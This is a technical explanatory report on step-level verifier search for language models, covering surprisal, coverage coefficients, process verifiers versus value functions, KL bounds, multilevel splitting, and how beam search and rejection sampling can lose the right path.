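# Step-level verifier search and outputs a language model would almost never sample

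## What it means for a model to almost never produce an output

In step-level verifier search, a language model writes an answer in stages. At each stage the model proposes several continuations, a second program (the verifier) scores them, and a search procedure keeps the better ones for the model to continue from. Researchers use the method mainly on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and formal proof. The model that proposes the steps is called the base model, and its weights stay fixed during the search. The method is interesting because it can produce an answer that the base model would almost never write through ordinary sampling, even though the base model proposed every step. "Almost never" needs a careful definition, because in one sense it applies to nearly everything a language model writes, since the model would be very unlikely to produce exactly the same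 text again.

### The probability of a whole answer

A language model writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given a question x and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a complete answer y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is therefore a product:

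P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The formula is exact. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) notes that it is ordinary conditional probability and holds for any generative model; models that write from left to right make the factors easy to read off. It also holds for larger units, such as lines of working.

Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so we use surprisal, the negative logarithm of an output's probability. An output's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. With natural logarithms, surprisal is measured in nats. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.69 nats, and a token with probability 0.37 has a surprisal of about 1 nat.

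### Improbable texts and improbable sets of texts

A 500-token answer with an average surprisal of 1 nat per token has probability e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷, so nobody will ever sample that exact text twice. This low probability doesn't indicate whether the answer is good or the problem is hard, because any other text of the same length and average surprisal is just as improbable, including whichever one the model writes next.

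Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, sampled a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on five mathematics benchmarks. Its responses averaged 10,422 tokens, and the entropy at each token (the expected surprisal of the next draw) averaged 0.44 nats. Multiplying the two averages gives a typical response a probability of very roughly 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, even though 54.5% of the responses were correct.

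A biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten behaves the same way. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with probability 0.00003. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is far less likely, at about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13%. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes more generally that the typical set, roughly the samples one would expect to see, often leaves out the most likely sequence.

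So the relevant quantity is usually the total probability of all acceptable answers, which this report writes as s. For example, suppose a puzzle asks for 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each once with ordinary arithmetic. The only solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8/3). A model can word that solution in countless ways, each with a negligible probability. The model almost never solves the puzzle only if those probabilities add up to a tiny total.

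When the question is about one particular text, such as an answer found by a search, it is useful to compare the text's surprisal with what is normal for the model. Mudireddy and colleagues prove that when a model generates a long text, the text's average surprisal per token converges to the average entropy of the token distributions along the way. They also argue informally that a text's average surprisal differs from that average entropy by more than α standard deviations with probability at most 1/α². In their tests on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own texts stayed within two standard deviations. An article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT were both several standard deviations above the expected value, which makes them "under-typical" for Llama. A passage of *Alice in Wonderland* was below the expected value because the model had memorised it.

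Excess surprisal seems to be higher on harder problems. Wu and colleagues took solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and computed the probability their base model assigned to them. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination that the base model could solve but its further-trained version could not, the solutions had a surprisal of about 0.5 nats per token, compared with about 2.2 where both models failed. The base model missed only two of the thirty problems at 8,192 samples, so this comparison rests on very few cases. Being under-typical also does not by itself make a text notable. Mudireddy and colleagues argue that almost every long grammatical text is under-typical for any given model, and most of those texts are useless.

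The two measures can also give different results. Suppose a model opens the puzzle with 8 ÷ 3 only once in a thousand attempts. That step has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. If surprisal varies by about 1 nat per token, the total for an explained solution of 500 tokens varies by about 22 nats from one answer to the next, which is too much for excess surprisal to reveal the rare step. But a solution that sets out its steps in order has to begin with that step, so s cannot exceed one in a thousand. This makes s the better measure of whether a model can solve a problem.

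### What a model could produce in principle

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. A language model's literal support doesn't separate outputs the model can produce from outputs it cannot, because it excludes nothing. The last stage of the model's computation is a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every token gets some probability, and so, as Wu and colleagues note, does every finite text that the generation rules permit. These texts include correct proofs, subtly wrong proofs and pages of noise. The literal support is therefore the same for a trained model as for a network with random weights.

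People commonly truncate the distribution before sampling, which reduces the probability of some unlikely tokens to exactly zero. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that sampling from the full distribution of the early model GPT-2 Large gave incoherent text. They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens whose combined probability is too high. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) attributes the tail to the softmax, which has to give unrealistic continuations some probability. If the tail held 5% of the probability at every token, the chance of writing 500 tokens without drawing from it would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹².

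Two common remedies are top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens at each point, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and scale up those of the kept tokens. In the puzzle, if top-p sampling discards the division sign after the first 8, the orderly solution has probability zero, and no number of samples will produce it.

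There is a case for discarding low-probability tokens. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model approximates. Some of the continuations to which a softmax gives nonzero probability are therefore artefacts, with zero probability in the true distribution. But a threshold can also discard good tokens that are rare, and Finlayson and colleagues also propose a method that identifies some tokens with nonzero true probability without using a threshold.

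A claim that a model cannot produce an answer therefore applies to the model and its sampling settings together. Wu and colleagues, for example, used top-p sampling at 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6. Temperature divides the scores before the softmax, and values below 1 shift probability towards tokens that were already likely. An answer may be missing from their samples because the model gave it low probability or because the settings removed it.

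### Support within a budget

A more useful notion is effective support: the outputs that a model has a realistic chance of producing within a stated number of samples. If one sample is acceptable with probability s, then n independent samples include at least one acceptable answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a model produces an output with probability s per sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is about 63% when s equals 1/n and about 1% when s is a hundred times smaller. The threshold for "almost never" is therefore around 1/n, and it falls as n increases.

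The share of questions a model solves can rise sharply with the number of samples. Wu and colleagues tested a base model on dice-roll probability questions from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles. With four samples per question, the model solved none of them. With 2,048 it solved 54%, and with 8,192 it solved all of them. An experimenter who stopped at four would have concluded that the whole task was out of reach. Some of the increase may come from lucky guesses, since each answer is a single fraction and only the final answer is checked. Wu and colleagues warn that with many samples, even rare false acceptances can affect the count.

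A run of failures is also weaker evidence that success is extremely unlikely than it may seem. After 8,192 samples without a success, the 95% upper limit on s, the probability that a single sample succeeds, is still 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 2,700. A model that succeeds once in 3,000 samples would produce no successes in 8,192 samples about one time in fifteen. Counting alone can therefore never show that a search found something with a probability of 10⁻¹². That requires estimating s by other means. Multiplying the token probabilities of the one text that the search found gives only a lower bound on s, because it leaves out every other acceptable text.

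*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a coverage profile that includes the sampling budget, N. Given a distribution of good answers, the profile measures the share of them to which the model assigns a probability at least N times lower than that distribution does. Using a ratio removes the confusion about length, since both probabilities shrink as texts grow longer. If the good distribution is the base model restricted to correct answers, the ratio is 1/s for every correct answer, however long, where s is the base model's probability of producing a correct answer. The profile then depends only on whether s is above or below 1/N.

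### Steps, prefixes and verifiers

Written out, the solution to the puzzle has three steps:

1. 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3, which leaves 3, 8 and 8/3.
2. 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, which leaves 8 and 1/3.
3. 8 ÷ 1/3 = 24.

A step is the unit the search adds and checks at one time. Here a step is a line of arithmetic, but it can also be a single token or, in formal proof, a tactic (a command that transforms what remains to be proved). The steps chosen so far form an unfinished answer, called a prefix.

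An outcome verifier scores only finished answers. For this puzzle, a few lines of code could check that the expression uses each number once and equals 24. The simplest way to use such a verifier is best-of-N, which draws N whole answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score. The corresponding measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct, averaged over the questions if there are several. Suppose the model opens with 8 ÷ 3 once in a thousand attempts, as before, and finishes correctly in 30% of those. Then s is 0.0003, pass@1,000 is 26% and pass@10,000 is 95%.

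Pass@N is the highest success rate best-of-N can reach. A perfect verifier reaches it, but an imperfect one may fail to select a correct answer that is within the model's effective support. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) drew eight answers per question on seven benchmarks. On average, 74.7% of the questions had a correct answer among the eight. The best verifier in their first trials picked a correct answer for 65.5%, slightly below the 66.2% from taking the most common answer.

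A process verifier scores prefixes, so it can guide the search before any answer is finished. What it scores them for matters a great deal, because a valid step may not be a promising one. For example, the puzzle could be started with 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3 or 8 × 3 = 24. Both lines are valid, meaning that the arithmetic is right and the rules allow it. The second looks better, but only the first is promising. The second leaves 24, 3 and 8, and the solver can't make 24 using all three.

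A verifier that checks only validity would pass both steps, but one that estimates promise would score them differently. The standard measure of promise is the value function. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a prefix as the expected reward if the base model completes it, which for a reward of 1 or 0 is the chance of success. With the numbers above, the value is 0.3 after 8 ÷ 3, zero after 8 × 3, and 0.0003 before the model has written anything. A prefix would have a higher value under a model that completed the solution more often, whereas the validity of a step doesn't depend on the model.

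A wrong step can also lead to a correct answer. A model might write 3 − 8/3 = 2/3, which is wrong, and still end with the correct expression. Zhang and colleagues report both correct answers that follow from incorrect steps and incorrect answers that follow from correct ones. They see this as a serious flaw in a common method of training process verifiers, which labels a step by completing the solution from it several times and counting how often the final answer is right. Users of this method often describe the resulting label as a measure of the step's correctness, although it measures the step's promise.

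Their comparison suggests that choosing among answers and locating errors are different skills. One verifier was trained on 860,000 examples labelled by completion, and another on 264,000 examples labelled by humans. The first was slightly better at choosing among eight answers (65.9% against 64.9%) but much worse at locating the first error in a solution. Its average F1 score, which balances finding the errors against passing the solutions that have none, was 40.1 against 56.5. The one-point lead in choosing answers is too small to rely on, unlike the 16.4-point gap in locating errors.

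"Process reward model", the usual name for a learned process verifier, can refer to a model that judges whether a step is correct or one that estimates future success from that step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reserves the term for correctness and notes that other work uses it for something closer to a value function. *AgentPRM* (2025), which concerns models that carry out tasks over many actions, mainly uses it for "promise", the expected future success after an action. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses "reward model" for the local judgment and "value model" for the long-term one. Human labels can also blur the distinction. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the neutral label could cover a poor suggestion that was technically valid. Whether 8 × 3 = 24 then counted for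 or against a solution depended on how the experimenters treated neutral labels afterwards.

The subject raises two main questions. The first is whether search can find acceptable answers when s is so small that no practical number of whole samples would include one. Checking each step can in principle find such answers with far less compute, but only if the verifier can tell a promising prefix from a merely valid one. The second is whether an answer found this way is new knowledge or a reweighting of what the model already contained. Researchers disagree about this, and checking whether the answer was in the model's literal support cannot settle it, because an untruncated model gives every answer some probability from the start.

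## Why checking each step makes improbable outputs affordable

Suppose an answer takes 20 steps, each step has exactly one right continuation, and the base model proposes it with probability 0.1. The probability of the whole path is then 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If no other path leads to an acceptable answer, s is also 10⁻²⁰. Ten samples from any point on the path would probably include the right continuation, but sampling whole answers would take about 10²⁰ attempts on average, or about three million years at a million answers per second.

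A perfect process verifier is a program that accepts only the right continuation at each step. With one, the search draws continuations one at a time, appends the first one the verifier accepts, and moves to the next step. On average, each step takes ten draws and the whole answer takes about 200. A little over 300 draws are enough for a 99% chance of finishing.

Many searches instead draw a fixed batch of continuations at each step, because a model can generate a batch in parallel. The batch has to be much larger than ten. A batch of ten contains the right continuation 65% of the time, so the chance that all 20 batches contain it is about 1 in 5,300. With 73 draws per step, or 1,460 in all, the search succeeds 99% of the time. If the model used the same 1,460 steps to generate 73 whole answers, the chance that one of them would be the right path is 7 × 10⁻¹⁹.

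If the right continuations have probabilities p₁ to p_T, the average costs are:

- whole answers: 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T) attempts
- one step at a time: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_T draws

Without the verifier, the numbers of tries needed for each step multiply, because the model has to get every step right in the same attempt. With the verifier, they add, because the search can keep each right step once it has appeared. A combination lock works the same way. A lock with 20 dials of ten digits each has 10²⁰ combinations, but if each dial clicks at its right digit, 200 trials are enough to open it.

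The path in the example has a surprisal of 46 nats. Whole-answer sampling needs the same number of draws however those nats are spread over the steps, but step-by-step search needs the fewest draws when they are spread evenly. An answer with two steps, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, would also have a surprisal of 46 nats, but the search would need 2 × 10¹⁰ draws.

### The rarest necessary step

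Suppose one of the 20 steps has a probability of one in a million, and each of the other 19 still has a probability of 0.1. The search then takes 1,000,190 draws on average, all but 190 of them on the rare step. A 99% chance of getting past that step takes about 4.6 million draws. A better verifier wouldn't help, because it can only accept or reject what the model proposes.

In the 24 puzzle, the model opens with 8 ÷ 3 only once in a thousand attempts. With s at 0.0003, sampling whole answers takes about 3,300 attempts, or 10,000 lines of arithmetic. Checking each line cuts this to slightly over 1,000 lines. The reduction is only tenfold, compared with a factor of 10¹⁹ in the 20-step example, because nearly all of the improbability is in the opening line.

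The number of samples the search needs depends on the steps the answer requires. At each step, as with whole answers, this number depends on the combined probability of all the continuations that would work, so a rare idea does not raise it if a common alternative exists.

The amount of sampling needed also depends on the size of the steps. A line with a probability of one in a million might consist of six tokens with a probability of 0.1 each. A verifier that could judge the line after every token would reduce the sampling needed from a million lines to about 60 tokens. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that a search can also submit every token in the vocabulary to a perfect verifier instead of waiting for the model to propose the right one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, finding the right token then takes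 at most 100,000 verifier calls, however improbable it is. The base model's probabilities no longer affect the number of calls needed, and the verifier alone determines the choice. This doesn't work for whole lines, because there are far too many possible lines to list.

Checking less often has the opposite effect. Suppose the verifier in the original 20-step example can judge a prefix only after every k steps. The search then has to draw k right steps in a row before it can keep any of them, and it generates 20 × 10ᵏ steps on average.

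| The verifier can judge a prefix | Average number of steps drawn |
|---|---|
| after every step | 200 |
| after every 2 steps | 2,000 |
| after every 5 steps | 2 million |
| after every 10 steps | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| only at the end | 2 × 10²¹ |

A verifier that checks only validity can have a similar problem even if it runs at every step. If a wrong turn consists of valid lines and can be detected only five steps later, the search has to keep wrong prefixes as well as the right one until then.

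### How much selection can change the odds

Best-of-N can return an answer y only if y is among the N samples. Each sample is y with probability P(y), so the chance that at least one of them is y is at most N × P(y). Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of any output by at most N, whichever verifier it uses.

The same argument applies to a search that draws N continuations at each step and keeps one. The probability that it keeps a given continuation is at most N times the probability that the base model gives to it. Multiplying over T steps gives

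P_search(y | x) ≤ Nᵀ × P(y | x)

Best-of-N on whole answers and step-level search both draw N × T steps, but the most they can multiply an output's probability by is N for best-of-N and Nᵀ for step-level search. With five draws at each of 20 steps, the step-level limit is 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴. With any verifier, this search would therefore find a path of probability 10⁻²⁰ at most about once in a million runs. For best-of-5 on whole answers, the chance of finding it is at most 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

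Nᵀ is also the number of complete answers in a tree where every prefix has N continuations. The search generates only N × T of the tree's branches, because it never extends the prefixes that the verifier rejects. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes selection by blocks as effectively scoring an exponentially large number of full sequences. The same limit applies to procedures that keep several prefixes at once, if N is the largest number of continuations they draw from any one prefix.

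A search can fall far short of the limit because extra draws at easy steps don't make up for too few at a hard one. With 73 draws per step, Nᵀ is about 10³⁷, so the limit doesn't come close to ruling out a path with probability 10⁻²⁵. But if one step on that path has a probability of one in a million, 73 draws have at most a 0.007% chance of including it, and the whole search can't succeed more often than that.

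A second limit uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the search moves away from the base model. It is the average, over the answers that the search returns, of the logarithm of P_search(y | x) / P(y | x). From the limit above it follows immediately that the divergence is at most T × log N. Beirami and colleagues prove a tighter result for a single selection among N samples:

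KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami and colleagues show with a small example that this expression, which earlier papers commonly treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the expression keeps growing with N. It is close to exact when every output is so improbable that the N samples are unlikely to contain duplicates, as is usual with long texts.

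The step-by-step version comes from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The method draws N continuations, each a block of a fixed number of tokens, scores them with a learned value function, keeps the best, and repeats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence for this kind of search is at most the expected number of blocks times the bound for one selection. For T blocks, the total bound is T × (log N − (N − 1)/N).

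In the 20-step example, ten draws per step allow a KL divergence from the base model of at most 1.4 nats per step, or 28 nats in total. A search that always returned the right path would have a divergence of 46 nats, the path's surprisal. The KL bound therefore rules out reliable success with ten draws per step. The Nᵀ limit does not rule it out, because 10²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 1. With 73 draws per step, the KL bound rises to 66 nats, while choosing the best of 73 whole answers allows at most 3.3 nats.

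In experiments, blockwise selection has needed fewer candidates than best-of-K, as these bounds suggest. Mudgal and colleagues report that it could match the reward of best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates, using rewards for response length, for helpfulness and harmlessness, and for summary quality. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two methods on 1,024 prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, measuring the reward on whichever objective came out worst. Choosing among four candidates for every 16 tokens gave a higher reward than choosing among 16 responses of 256 tokens. A response of that length has 16 blocks, so the first method can raise its probability by a factor of at most 4¹⁶, or about four billion, and the second by a factor of at most 16.

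These experiments concern better responses, not extremely improbable ones. Researchers who work on aligning models usually treat divergence as undesirable, because a model that moves far from its starting distribution may lose abilities or exploit flaws in the reward. Mudgal and colleagues concentrate on divergences below 10 nats for this reason. Reliably finding an answer with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ requires a divergence of 46 nats, and the verifier must remain trustworthy that far from the base model's usual output.

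### What the formal results assume

Rohatgi and colleagues express the difference in computation with two coverage coefficients, which both compare the base model with a target distribution. When answers are either right or wrong, the natural target is the base model restricted to right answers, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one.

- The sequence-level coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of the target's probability for a whole answer to the base model's.
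- The step-level coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio for a single step, given its prefix.

In the 20-step example, the coefficients are 10²⁰ and 10. If one step has a probability of one in a million, they become 10²⁵ and 10⁶.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that sampling whole answers and rejecting the bad ones takes a number of samples roughly proportional to the sequence-level coefficient. If an exact value function is available, sampling and rejecting at every step takes a number of draws roughly proportional to the step-level coefficient times the number of steps. The step-level coefficient is never larger than the sequence-level coefficient. For an answer of T steps, it can be at most 2 while the sequence-level coefficient is 2ᵀ or more. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits and only the string of 100 zeros is acceptable. The sequence-level coefficient is then about 10³⁰, and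 the step-level coefficient is 2.

Their proof relies on the fact that, at each step, the target's probability divided by the base model's equals the value function after the step divided by the value function before it. When these ratios are multiplied over a whole correct answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final value, 1, divided by the initial value, s. In the puzzle, the value starts at 0.0003, rises a thousandfold to 0.3 with the line 8 ÷ 3, and rises by a further factor of 3.3 by the end. The product of these factors is 1/s, or about 3,300, which is roughly how many whole answers must be sampled to get a correct one. In step-level search, the number of samples needed at each step depends on that step's factor rather than on the product.

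This argument relies heavily on the assumption that the value function is exact. In the 20-step example, the value is 10⁻¹⁹ after the right first step and zero after any other. The value function can guide the search only if its estimates distinguish these two values. Estimating them by sampling completions from the base model would take about 10¹⁹ completions, which would only move the computation from the search to the verifier. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact value is typically intractable. Their algorithm, VGB, tolerates bounded errors in the value function by sometimes going back a step.

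They also prove a converse. In the worst case, an algorithm that can only sample from the base model and score finished answers needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to the sequence-level coefficient. The proof uses a model that outputs random bits and assigns higher reward to a randomly chosen set of strings. A failed string doesn't help locate a good one, so no strategy can do much better than guessing. Real problems usually have more structure, and the lower bound doesn't apply to a solver that uses it. For example, a solver that knows the rules of the 24 puzzle can rule out many expressions without trying them.

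Botta and colleagues study the slightly different task of finding any one string that satisfies a constraint and has nonzero probability under the model. The search does not have to reproduce a target distribution. The researchers prove two hardness results for algorithms without a process verifier.

Theorem 1 concerns a model that the algorithm can learn about only by querying it. The model generates T − 1 random bits, then a last bit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one hidden string of T − 1 bits, when it makes the number even. The task is to produce a string with an even number of ones, so the only valid output is the hidden string followed by its last bit. Botta and colleagues say this takes at least 2ᵀ⁻¹ queries on average. Trying the strings in random order actually takes about half that many, but the number still grows exponentially with T. Botta and colleagues consider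 this obstacle plausible in practice, because language models often behave unpredictably on improbable text and long strings give them more chances to do so.

Theorem 2 removes the secrecy. The model writes random bits, and the algorithm can use this fact. Each bit decides whether to include one number from a list, and the included numbers must add up to a given total. This is a version of the knapsack problem. Checking a finished string only requires adding up the included numbers, but finding a correct string is NP-hard, so no efficient method always works unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

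Their positive result uses a perfect process verifier, a program that decides whether a prefix can be extended to a string that satisfies the constraint. Suppose the model writes T random bits and only the string of zeros is acceptable. On average, sampling whole strings takes 2ᵀ × T calls to the model, while checking every bit takes 2T. For 20 bits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

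A process verifier does not by itself solve either of the two hard problems. In the problem from Theorem 1, every prefix can be extended to a string with an even number of ones, so the verifier accepts everything until the last bit and gives no guidance. It checks only the constraint, but the difficulty comes from the model. A value function in the sense of Rohatgi and colleagues depends on the model too. It would be zero for every prefix that departs from the hidden string, so a search could follow it to the answer in about 2T draws. In the knapsack problem, a perfect verifier makes the search easy, but to check the empty prefix it has to decide whether the problem has any solution, which is itself NP-hard.

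Knowing that a prefix can be completed is also not enough to reproduce the target distribution, which is the base model's distribution over correct answers. Botta and colleagues give the example of a model that writes random bits, where any string containing at least one zero is acceptable. The verifier accepts every bit before the last and rejects the last bit only if it would make the string all ones. The string of ones ending in a single zero therefore comes up twice as often as any other acceptable string. Sampling with an exact value function reproduces the target distribution exactly, in this case by making a one slightly less likely at each earlier step.

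These results don't show that s is tiny for the problems people care about. It is tiny in the 20-step example because the model has the same one-in-ten chance at every step, so each added step divides s by ten. Chen and colleagues discuss a general bound, based on the KL divergence between the training data and the model, which suggests that best-of-N may need exponentially more samples as answers get longer, since the divergence usually grows with length. But when they trained models on a graph reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to length while the coverage profile stayed about the same, and best-of-N continued to work. Whole-answer sampling can therefore sometimes work for long answers. Step-level search has its large advantage when the risk of error compounds over many steps.

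### Rare events before language models

People were replacing one improbable event with a series of likelier ones long before language models. Engineers and physicists do this to estimate the probabilities of rare events by simulation, using a method called multilevel splitting. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) cites work on the method from 1951. To estimate the probability that a random quantity exceeds a very high level, the method sets a series of lower levels. The probability of exceeding the highest level is the probability of exceeding the first, times the probability of exceeding the second given the first, and so on. The method copies simulations that reach a level, continues them from there, and stops the others. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes the intermediate states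 as gateways to the rare event, and is concerned with probabilities of about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹². Twelve levels with a conditional probability of 0.1 each would reach 10⁻¹².

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) identifies two practical difficulties: estimating each conditional probability efficiently and choosing the levels well. Estimating the probabilities is fairly easy for language models, because a model can generate any number of continuations from any prefix. Choosing the levels is much the same problem as finding a good process verifier, since a level is useful only if reaching it makes the final event more likely.

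Splitting can also estimate s when s is too small to estimate by counting successes. In the 20-step example, the estimate is the product of the shares of continuations that the verifier accepts at each step. With 1,000 draws per step, or 20,000 in all, it would typically be within about 40% of the true value of 10⁻²⁰. If several continuations are acceptable at a step, the search has to continue from a fair sample of them, because always keeping the highest-scoring one would bias the estimate.

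Splitting can need even fewer samples if the levels are very close together. *Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) gives a version that takes log(1/p) samples on average to reach an event of probability p, compared with 1/p for ordinary simulation. For p = 10⁻²⁰, that is 46 samples. But each sample has to come from the distribution above the current level, and producing one can take considerable computation.

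Aldous and Vazirani (1994), in *"Go With the Winners" Algorithms*, analyse a similar search method, which runs several copies of a randomised search at once and regularly moves the copies doing badly to the positions of those doing well. *Substochastic Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2017) describes the version for trees, where the aim is to reach the deepest leaf. The copies, or walkers, descend at random, one level at a time, and any walker that reaches a dead end jumps to the position of one that can still go on. If every wrong step in the 20-step example led straight to a dead end, at least one of 73 walkers would reach the end 99% of the time, by the same calculation as for 73 draws per step.

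The scheme needs no value function, but because it only recognises dead ends, it is vulnerable to branches that go on for a while and lead nowhere. More walkers don't always help. In *Go With the Winners: When more Randomness lowers Chance of Success*, Saha found trees for which increasing the number of walkers from polynomial to exponential in the depth lowers the chance of success from a constant to an exponentially small value.

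Better information about prefixes can remove this problem. In *OPTS-TTPO*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) use a tree search that returns to the prefixes where a new continuation is expected to bring the largest improvement, then samples new continuations from the current model. They prove that, in a deterministic setting with exact values, a larger search budget never lowers the expected return. In tests on 32 small binary trees, each of 1,920 budget increases improved the result. With a learned value function, results improved in aggregate, but the proof no longer applies.

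## Search procedures and how each can lose the right path

With a perfect process verifier, the choice of search procedure hardly matters, because the first continuation the verifier accepts is always right. Real verifiers sometimes give the right prefix a low score, or detect a mistake only some steps later. Whether the search can recover from such an error depends on which prefixes it has kept. Some procedures permanently delete low-scoring prefixes, while others can return to them.

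### Stepwise rejection sampling

Stepwise rejection sampling keeps a single prefix. It draws a continuation from the base model, accepts it with a probability proportional to the estimated value of the extended prefix, and draws again after a rejection. The search therefore picks each continuation with a probability proportional to

p(step | prefix) × V̂(prefix + step)

where V̂ is the estimated value. Once it has accepted a step, it never reconsiders it.

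Small errors in V̂ can build up. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, where any string without a c is acceptable. Their value function is exact, except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is an a. With ε at 10%, the search picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, it writes about 524 a's on average instead of 500, a shift of one and a half standard deviations. In general, the distance from the target distribution grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the number of steps, until it levels off. The search still never writes a c, so every string it returns is acceptable. This kind of error therefore matters much less to someone who wants a single right answer than to someone who wants a representative sample of them.

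A late verifier is a bigger problem. In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the verifier scores each prefix with the true value of the prefix one step earlier. All candidates for the next step then get the same score, so the search reproduces the base model.

In the example of 20 steps with a one-in-ten chance each, suppose the verifier can detect a wrong step only after the following step. The search then accepts whatever first step it draws. If that step is wrong, the verifier rejects every second step and the search gets stuck. Its chance of completing the right path is 10⁻²⁰, the same as with ordinary sampling. With the same verifier, a search that could go back one step would need only about 400 draws.

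### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of prefixes, W, called the beam width. It extends each prefix in several ways, ranks all the extended prefixes by score, keeps the top W and deletes the rest. A wider beam keeps a right prefix that ranks just below a narrower beam's cutoff, but the search cannot recover a prefix once it has deleted it.

Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example (Example C.1) in which beam search fails even though every score is exact. The base model writes H random bits. An answer that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise. An answer that starts with 1 always gets a reward of 2^(1−H/2), which for H = 40 is 2⁻¹⁹, or about two millionths.

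A prefix's value is its average reward. After an opening 1, the value is 2⁻¹⁹. After an opening 0, the model has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of filling the second half with zeros, so the value is 2⁻²⁰, half as much. Bits 2 to 20 don't affect the reward, so these values stay the same until the midpoint, and every prefix that starts with 1 outranks every prefix that starts with 0. At the midpoint, 2¹⁹ prefixes start with 1, enough to fill any beam of up to 524,288. The search therefore deletes the whole 0 branch, including answers with a reward of 1, and returns an answer with a reward of about two millionths. For H bits, the beam has to be wider than 2^(H/2−1) to avoid this.

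Stepwise rejection sampling does far better with the same scores. It chooses in proportion to value, so a third of runs start with 0. In the second half of each of these runs, any 1 has a value of zero, so the search accepts only zeros, which takes about two draws per bit. These runs all earn the full reward.

Beam search fails here because it ranks prefixes by the average reward of their completions, when the aim is to find the best completion. A beam of one would succeed if the scores gave the best reward reachable from each prefix, but researchers usually train value functions on sampled completions, so the functions estimate the average. Rohatgi and colleagues add that beam search does better than sampling on some other problems, so neither method is always preferable.

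The example also depends on graded rewards. If every answer is either right or wrong, even a beam of one reaches a right answer when it uses exact values and considers every possible continuation. A prefix's value is an average over its continuations, so at least one continuation has a value as high as the prefix's, and the search can always avoid falling to a value of zero. On right-or-wrong problems, beam search fails because the scores are inaccurate or because none of the continuations it sampled was right.

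### Beams ranked by the model's own probabilities

Some beam searches have no process verifier and rank prefixes by their probability under the base model. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that draws N continuations from each prefix and estimates each continuation's probability as its share of the draws. A prefix's score is the sum of the logarithms of these estimates. A reward model scores only the finished answers in the last beam.

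The token-level coverage coefficient, C, measures a problem's difficulty. It is 1 divided by the base model's probability of the right token at the hardest step. One theorem shows that, on some problems, plain beam search loses the right answer at least half the time if N, the number of draws per prefix, is no more than C²/16. If the right token has a probability of 1%, C is 100 and the theorem applies to any N up to 625, even though the right token would usually appear within the first few hundred draws.

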